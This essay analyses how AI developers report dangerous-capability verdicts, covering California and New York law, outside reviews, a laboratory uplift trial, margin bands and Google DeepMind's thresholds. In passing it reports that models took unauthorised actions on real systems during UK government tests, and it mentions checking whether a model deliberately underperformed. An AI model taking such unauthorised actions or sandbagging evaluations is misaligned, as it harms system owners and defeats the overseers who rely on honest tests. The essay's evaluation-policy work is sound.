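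The good-faith exception is broad. In the earlier test with a threshold of 50%, a developer whose model scored 45% could say "not crossed" and defend this as reasonable, even though there was a 16% chance that the verdict was wrong. If the model had scored 60% and the developer had no other evidence, the same statement would be very hard to defend. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell these cases apart, so the law is difficult to enforce unless the Attorney General can get the records.

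Precautionary wording is even safer for the developer, since "treated as High" is mainly a claim about safeguards. One objection, raised in a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The law partly addresses this by requiring larger developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. But it doesn't say how detailed a summary must be, so a developer worried about liability could reasonably conclude that a short one is less likely to include something that turns out to be misleading.

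Developers may redact the documents that the law requires them to publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Read literally, this duty has a large gap because it applies only when a developer "redacts information in a document". A developer that blacks out a column in a system card's table of scores has to keep that column. If the card never included the table, the developer arguably hasn't redacted anything, and this part of the law wouldn't require it to keep the scores. The rule also doesn't require a developer to keep the model, so even complete records might be impossible to check against new tests.

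Under the law, a larger developer can also be fined up to $1 million for each false or misleading statement, and only the Attorney General can bring a case. For a company just above the revenue limit, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Amendments to earlier drafts cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to another California Legislature analysis.

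Employees may be the best source of evidence for a case. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of it to the Attorney General or a federal authority, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the company committed it. A tester who knew that a published "no" contradicted the scores would probably be protected for reporting it, but a contractor who did the same work might not be, because the amendments removed coverage for contractors.

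The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 went further on records. It would have required developers to keep records of their tests and results detailed enough for a third party to repeat the procedure, for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterwards. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, so a developer that operates in New York should check whether the amended text still includes this requirement.

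### What outside reviewers could see

Outside checks on verdicts differ mainly in what the reviewers can access. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 verdict had only public documents. They thought Anthropic's conclusion followed from what it had published, and they could see where the evidence was thin. For example, only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons, and as far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated CB-2 test since 28 May. But they could not find out whether Anthropic had left out anything important.

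The reviewers were particularly concerned that Anthropic had given a near-final version of the model to third parties to test for other dangers, but had not disclosed any third-party test for chemical and biological weapons. They asked that, at a minimum, a third party see all the non-public data behind the verdict, get answers to its follow-up questions, and publish its own conclusions. They cited SecureBio's review of a recent Anthropic risk report as an example to follow.

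METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did a review of that kind on a different subject: Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic shared non-public material with the reviewers, who also drew on information from a previous review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. This doesn't mean the risk was high, but a reader who saw only "very low" would not have known that reviewers with inside information found the argument inadequate. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

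The terms of a review affect how much readers should trust it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to redact their review for METR or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and they didn't change any of their conclusions in response to its feedback. But readers never see a review that a company has vetoed. Suppose reviewers write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and companies veto half of the critical ones. The public would see eight reviews, 75% of them favourable, when only 60% of the original ten were. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms for future reviews.

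SecureBio's terms are stricter. It helped write AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments, and has published its own rules for applying it. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and states publicly if it thinks its access was insufficient. It sometimes accepts money from companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. A developer can see the report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but can't have unfavourable findings removed. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

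SecureBio had 18 days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report. For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, it had access to two pre-release versions only from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content off. GPT-5.5 beat all the human experts' scores on the knowledge tests, but the results on longer tasks were less conclusive. One or two weeks is enough to run existing question sets many times, but not to run anything like a two-month laboratory trial. A pre-release check can therefore confirm a developer's scores fairly well, but it is much less useful for finding out whether those scores mean the model can help a novice.

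SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private and gives developers only summary scores, so that developers can't train models to pass. This makes the results more trustworthy, but other outsiders can't repeat the tests. SecureBio could publish a cryptographic commitment to each private question set, and an auditor could later confirm that it had used the same questions on two models.

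Governments have access that most outsiders lack, but they publish only some of what they find. The UK's AI Security Institute published its cybersecurity results for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* notes that limited time and resources constrained the testers behind an earlier government report on an Anthropic model. Developers can also withdraw access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model at the time. It had also paused some external cybersecurity tests after models took unauthorised actions on real systems during tests by the UK institute. Anthropic's safety concern about those tests was reasonable, but the company was still deciding whether anyone else could check its verdicts.

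### A laboratory trial of the models of 2025

Hong and colleagues' trial, the practical study of 153 people that CSIS cited, comes closest so far to a later check on the precautionary verdicts of 2025. It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, shortly after Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI models beforehand.

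Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks with harmless materials, from measuring small volumes of liquid and growing cells to more advanced molecular work. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. Those in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

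The main result was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting people's chances by about three quarters to AI more than doubling them.

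The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Only 6.6% of the internet group did, and at that rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate to about 12%. By a rough calculation, a trial would need around 430 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that increase.

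Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because someone who starts a task ahead will usually also be ahead at the next few steps. The researchers then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI increased success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main one.

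Suppose that before the trial someone thought there was an even chance that the models doubled the odds of success, and otherwise expected no effect. The trial had a 64% chance of finding nothing significant if the models doubled the odds, and about a 95% chance if they had no effect. After the null result, the chance that the models doubled the odds is therefore 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. For a tripling, the same calculation gives 22%. The true figures should be somewhat lower, because the AI group did slightly worse.

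The trial therefore makes large uplift from the models of mid-2025 less likely, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4. Anthropic had said only that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with basic scientific training, and the trial couldn't confidently rule it out either. The stronger safeguards would still have been justified after the trial, because someone who had put the chance of doubled odds at only 10% beforehand would still put it at 7% afterwards, which is above a 5% limit for saying "not crossed".

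The trial tests specific verdicts even less directly. Participants could switch between models, so the trial has no separate result for Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available for only the last 12 of the 39 sessions. The trial also left out some obstacles that would stop a real attacker, since nobody had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. On the other hand, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and people with more practice might have got more help.

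The trial would have been far more useful if Anthropic had promised in advance to withdraw the precautionary label from Opus 4 if the upper end of the confidence interval fell below a twofold increase. Hong and colleagues' result would not have met that condition, so everyone would have known the question was still open. The paper appeared in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4's release, too late to inform decisions about that model.

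In September 2026, Anthropic said that its evaluations from the previous year had demonstrated that its older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. This is a much stronger claim than "cannot rule out", though it may concern research by trained scientists rather than help for novices. The article doesn't specify which models Anthropic meant. If they include Opus 4, Anthropic has in effect changed a provisional "yes" to a "no", and should explain which evidence changed its mind.

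### Retesting open and closed models

Anyone repeating the trial with the same models would need the companies' help, because most leading models are closed, meaning they run only on servers the developer controls. The developer can withdraw a closed model or update it without changing its name. The 14 June issue of the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported that the US government had made Anthropic take down Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch on 9 June. The model was available again by early July, according to the 5 July issue. In the meantime, an outsider who doubted Anthropic's biology verdict could not have tested the public model. Once a company retires a model permanently, outsiders can no longer run new tests on it.

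Outsiders can retest an open-weight model without the developer's permission, because anyone can download it. A laboratory could take a model that its developer had labelled "not crossed", train it to stop refusing, give it better tools, and run the original tests again three years later. If the developer had published a hash of the weights, the laboratory could confirm that it was testing exactly the version the verdict covered. It wouldn't matter if the test questions had leaked after the verdict, because the weights were fixed before the leak, but testers would have to make sure that the model couldn't find the answers online.

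A wrong "no" does more damage when the weights are public. The developer of a closed model can add filters as soon as a retest reveals a problem, as OpenAI did with its safeguards after SecureBio's preliminary report. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Open models therefore need the most checking before release, even though they are the easiest to check afterwards. US policy may instead check them the least. The trade news site Forkast reports that the White House's AI framework of 4 August 2026 excludes open-weight models from federal security review.

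A developer can give closed models much of the same advantage by keeping the exact version it tested and letting an auditor run it later. Storage is cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on one ordinary hard drive. The developer would also have to keep the software that runs the model and protect the weights from theft for longer. If the developer includes a hash of the weights in its original commitment, the auditor can check that the model is the one the verdict was based on.

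When a company has not kept a closed model, researchers could use an open one with similar scores as a stand-in. SecureBio already puts both kinds through the same tests. If an open model matched Opus 4's old results and a large trial found that it gave novices no uplift, that would be some evidence about Opus 4, though fairly weak, because two models with the same score on a virology test may differ a lot in how well they explain things to a beginner.

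## Deciding what to add to a bare verdict

Making a verdict more informative on the day it comes out takes much less work than checking it later, which requires stored records and usually the developer's help. The developer can add a few lines giving a margin band ("far below", "near" or "above" the threshold), its confidence in the verdict, its decision rule, the name of whoever checked the evidence, and an expiry date. It can do this without publishing any test questions or model answers.

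### Five small additions

The margin band shows whether a "no" was comfortable or close. Like an overall score, it gives an attacker little help. But "not crossed, near" could point an attacker to a model that is almost as capable as one labelled "crossed" and has weaker safeguards, so a developer should strengthen the safeguards before publishing a "near". The easiest way to game the band is to set its borders after seeing the score. A developer whose model scored 38% could set the top of "far below" at 40%, and one whose model scored 42% could set it at 45%.

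Stating how confident the evaluators are in a verdict lets readers weigh it against other evidence. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. By the same method, a score of 45% has an interval from 36% to 55%, which includes a threshold of 50%. The interval for a score of 20% is 13% to 29%, which is entirely below that threshold.

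A developer can game this by presenting such an interval as its whole uncertainty, even though the interval leaves out any doubt about the proxy test. It can also claim more confidence than it has, because in biology the true answer is seldom discovered. As a partial remedy, the developer could forecast something that will be settled soon, such as whether an outside tester will put the model in the same band. Readers could then check over several releases whether its 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time.

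The decision rule is probably the best of the five to add, because it shows how the developer reasons and reveals almost nothing about the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives part of one. If the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards to match. This tells readers what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, but not how much evidence it takes to rule a crossing out, since Google mentions a safety margin without giving its size and describes the decision as holistic and led by experts. A rule that loose could easily support either verdict. A stranger should be able to apply a good rule to the results and reach the same verdict as the developer.

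Naming the checker lets readers look up the checker's own account, as they can with SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra. Google wrote that "third party evaluator(s)" had examined Gemini 3 Pro for chemical and biological risks and that their findings matched its own. Because Google didn't name them, readers can't ask them whether they agree with that summary, or even tell whether there was more than one. A name reveals nothing about the model, but it could attract thieves to a checker that holds hazardous material. A developer could game this addition by choosing a friendly checker, or by naming a respected one who saw only a small part of the evidence, so the name should come with a note of what the checker saw and who paid for the work. The Canadian post also calls for evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

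According to SecureBio, Virginia is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check developers' systems against safety benchmarks and give a seal of approval to those that complied. A seal would be more independent than a company's own verdict, but it would still be a bare verdict, and readers would need to know the rule for awarding it and when it expires.

With an expiry date, readers know when to stop relying on the verdict, but they learn only roughly when the developer plans to test again. A developer can get around it by choosing a distant date or renewing the verdict without new tests. Some companies reassess models after certain events instead. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind reassesses a new version of a model if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. That rule could miss a model that hasn't changed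 but that people have learned to use better. An expiry date guarantees that someone will look at such a model again, while Google's monitoring after launch only might catch the problem.

### One result in three versions

Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 harmless tasks and bases each verdict only on whether the score reaches a threshold of 50%. Model B scores 45% and Model C scores 20%. Before testing, the developer defined "far below" as under 40%, "near" as at least 40% but under 50%, and "above" as 50% or more.

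| Version | Model B (45%) | Model C (20%) | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | "Not crossed." | "Not crossed." | 1 bit |
| With a band | "Not crossed, near." | "Not crossed, far below." | 1.6 bits |
| With band, confidence and checker | "Not crossed, near. We put the chance of a crossing between 20% and 50%. Tester X repeated the test and confirmed the score." | "Not crossed, far below. We put the chance of a crossing under 5%. Tester X repeated the test and confirmed the score." | 5.6 bits |

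Readers can tell the models apart using the band, but not from the bare verdict. The 5.6-bit figure assumes four possible confidence ranges and four possible entries for the checker, each adding 2 bits. The real figure is lower because a model near the threshold nearly always has a higher chance of a crossing than one far below it. The checker's name also gives readers information about the evidence rather than the model.

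In practice, the band may add more information than the increase from 1 bit to 1.6 suggests. If readers expect 60% of models to be far below the threshold, 30% to be near it and 10% to be above it, a bare verdict provides 0.47 bits on average and the band provides 1.3. Most of the gain comes from splitting up the "no" verdicts, which readers mostly expected.

The longest version gives readers a reason to object, because it shows that the developer announced "not crossed" for Model B while thinking the chance of a crossing might be as high as one in two. (The range allows for doubt about the proxy, which earlier brought the estimate to 38% for a score of 45%.) A developer that has to print that figure will probably either treat Model B as having crossed the threshold or explain why it doesn't. The band alone would put less pressure on the developer, because "near" could mean a 10% chance or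 a 45% chance.

### Google DeepMind's early-warning levels

Google DeepMind already uses something like a "near" band. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The alert is therefore partly a forecast, and the threshold has to be further below the critical level when models improve faster.

In August 2025, a Google model reached the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Google assesses together, for the first time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in certain scenarios and stages to be considered at the threshold. For the critical capability level (CCL), the results table has "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached" instead of a yes or no. Google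 added safeguards as a precaution and kept its threat models secret to prevent misuse. Readers could therefore learn that Google was unsure whether the model had reached the critical level, without being shown a method that an attacker could use.

In November, Google announced in the Gemini 3 Pro report that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the critical level. Developers should resolve provisional verdicts with a follow-up like this, but Google gave the result in one sentence and did not describe the analysis.

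Google rewrote the critical level in September, between the two reports. The old wording covered significant help to a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols that made the actor substantially more able to cause mass casualties. The new wording covers "low to medium resourced actors" and requires "additional expected harm at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold under the new framework. Yet it did significantly better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, and about the same on SecureBio's virology test.

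The band dropped from "near" for Deep Think to "far below" for Gemini 3 Pro, so anyone following only the bands would have concluded that the newer model was weaker. Google says the new framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, which may well be right. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save trained users time but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less training. But the model and the threshold changed together, so the band couldn't show how much each contributed to the drop. Google could have solved this by also stating where Deep Think would fall under the new wording. It kept the safeguards on for Gemini 3 Pro anyway, so the confusion affected readers more than safety.

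In cybersecurity, the models improved but stayed in the same band. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's test of key skills. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12, apparently on the same set, but none of 13 newer challenges from start to finish. Several models in a row can therefore receive the same "near" or "no" even as they improve a lot.

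Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added a Tracked Capability Level for the same group of weapons. It covers help that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The tracked level is a separate threshold for lesser harm, unlike the alert threshold, which shows how close a model is to enabling severe harm. A model that reaches the tracked level needs an assessment of the remaining risk before general release, but not the full written safety argument that Google requires at the critical level. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this good practice and suggests that other companies consider it.

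The new level makes some of Google's public statements harder to interpret. When Helen King told Axios in July that Google had not reached the threshold, she meant the critical level. Before April, that would have meant that no biology threshold required safeguards, but now a model could be below the critical level and above the tracked one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses this by assessing the model against each level separately, in a twelve-page section that also covers outside testing and whether the model deliberately underperformed.

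Google also lets itself move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when the alert was too sensitive. But a published verdict of "near" could then disappear even though the model hasn't changed, so Google should publish the old and new thresholds together.

Other organisations have similar schemes. METR wrote an example framework with "pre-hazard thresholds" below the hazardous ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for what the lab considers intolerable, and sorts models into the zones between them.

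### Warning levels for separate bottlenecks

The June 2026 proposal would go further than a single band by tying warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2 to separate bottlenecks in developing a weapon, perhaps dividing knowledge from execution.

A company might set one level for planning and another for practical work. A model would reach the planning level if teams using it finished a harmless design exercise in a quarter of the usual time, and the practical level if novices using it finished a harmless laboratory task with no more than two corrections from an expert. (Both figures are invented.) A model that reached only the planning level would still trigger stronger safeguards, even though it could get a "no" on the end-state threshold because it lacked the practical skill.

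Rating each bottleneck separately seems a good way to decide on safeguards, but publishing the ratings is riskier. Four bottlenecks with three possible bands each give 81 patterns, or up to 6.3 bits of information. That is almost as much as a whole-number score, and it is more dangerous because the pattern works like a breakdown by task. A company could instead publish only how many of the four bottlenecks are at a warning level, without naming them, which reveals at most 2.3 bits. It could give the full pattern to a government or an outside tester.

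Separate levels also produce more false alarms. If each of four independent triggers goes off wrongly for 10% of harmless models, at least one will go off for 34% of them. That is tolerable if the response is modest, such as closer monitoring, but not if every alarm blocks biologists from using the model.

### More borders to dispute

Every new level adds a border, and a model can fall just on the wrong side of it. A model with a true success rate of 40% on the 100-task test would get a bare "not crossed" in 97% of repeated tests. With the three bands, it would get "far below" 46% of the time and "near" 51% of the time. The developer would have replaced a stable answer with one close to a coin toss, which it and its critics could then dispute.

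A dispute over whether a model is "near" or "far below" the threshold matters less than one over whether it has crossed, as long as little depends on the answer. Calling a borderline model "near" may mean some extra monitoring. But if a developer has to redesign its safeguards at every border, it will fight over each one as hard as it now fights over the threshold.

The bands still work well for the two models in the example. If their scores are also their true success rates, repeated tests would put Model C in "near" or higher only about four times in a million, and Model B in "far below" 13% of the time. Three bands are enough to separate clear cases from close ones, but with ten, the band a model landed in would mostly reflect chance on a test of this size.

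More levels also let outsiders infer more by comparing verdicts. Ratings of "far below", "near" and "above" over three releases show a model's rate of progress better than two noes and a yes would. For overall capability this is mostly a benefit, since regulators need the warning and attackers gain little from knowing the trend. The extra information becomes a real objection to adding levels when the levels correspond to separate steps.

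A band can also give false comfort. "Far below" describes a score on a proxy, though readers may take it as a statement about danger. Weak elicitation can produce such a score, so "far below" needs more evidence of thorough elicitation than "near" does. If a news report drops the band, readers are no worse off than with a bare verdict.

### Bare verdicts and full risk reports

Few people argue that a company should publish only a verdict, but the main argument for a bare one is that it gives a clear trigger for decisions. King treats Google's critical level as such a trigger by tying launches to it. A probability or a forty-page discussion would not settle so clearly whether to launch. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that thresholds defined as a numerical level of unacceptable risk directly measure what people care about, but are hard to apply reliably because the estimates are so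 uncertain.

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June shows what can happen when nobody has agreed on a trigger for action. By SecureBio's account, US officials worried that people could get around the model's safeguards and raised this in informal talks. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals. The officials were worried about cyberattacks, and SecureBio expects improvisation to be more dangerous in biology. SecureBio also expects dangerous biological ability to emerge along a spectrum, not at one clear line. Any single trigger is therefore somewhat arbitrary, but officials still have to act at some point on the spectrum.

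A bare verdict reveals little hazardous information, and it is hard to spin if the rule for reaching it was fixed in advance. A developer that reports forty results can lead with the five most flattering, but a single verdict leaves it little to select from. Without a fixed rule, the developer can simply choose the verdict that suits it.

Supporters of full reports argue that outsiders need to see how a conclusion was reached in order to judge it. The Canadian post says evaluators should "maximize transparency" by default and withhold only sensitive material, such as hazardous datasets and ways around safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review of documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that a system card becomes serious when an outside reader can follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining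 risk. If a step is missing, even a candid and detailed card only summarises the company's judgement.

Companies have sometimes published much less than that. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google then published a six-page card, and Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called its information on safety tests "meager", according to a later Fortune article. But length is a poor guide to quality. The system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was 122 pages long, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). About 36 of those pages covered tests for the most severe risks, and only two covered outside evaluations.

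There is a strong case for publishing full reports, but not for replacing verdicts with them, because someone still has to decide whether to apply the stronger safeguards, and most people will never open the report. It makes more sense to publish in layers, as Google DeepMind does when it summarises its safety reports in shorter model cards. The verdict and its five additions go at the top, the evidence goes in the report, and the hazardous details go only to people who need them. A company with time for only two additions would do best to choose the decision rule and the margin band.

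### A checklist for the issuer

1. Before testing, fix the wording of the threshold, the borders of the bands and the decision rule. Publish them, or a commitment to them if they are sensitive.
2. Use the same verdict in the summary and the main text, and don't shorten "cannot rule out" to "crossed".
3. Give the margin band. If it is "far below", describe the effort that went into elicitation.
4. Give the chance of a crossing as a range, and say whether it allows for doubt about the proxy.
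5. Name the checker, and state what they saw, which version they tested, who paid them and whether they agree.
6. Set an expiry date, and list the events that would end the verdict sooner.
7. If the threshold or a border has moved, say where the previous model falls under the new one.
8. Withhold methods, hazardous answers, unfixed weaknesses and results for separate steps, and say what kind of information is missing.

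### A checklist for the reader

1. Find the wording of the threshold, and check whether it has changed since the last verdict.
2. Find out what the issuer concludes when the evidence is unclear. If it doesn't say, read "not crossed" as "not shown to have crossed".
3. If there is no margin band, allow for the possibility that the model is just below the threshold.
4. Check that the verdict covers the version you care about, with the same tools and safeguards.
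5. Read the checker's own account, and look for what they were not allowed to see.
6. Check the date, and ask whether anyone has since found a way to get more out of the model.
7. To compare two models with the same label, use their scores on the same test and ignore the label.
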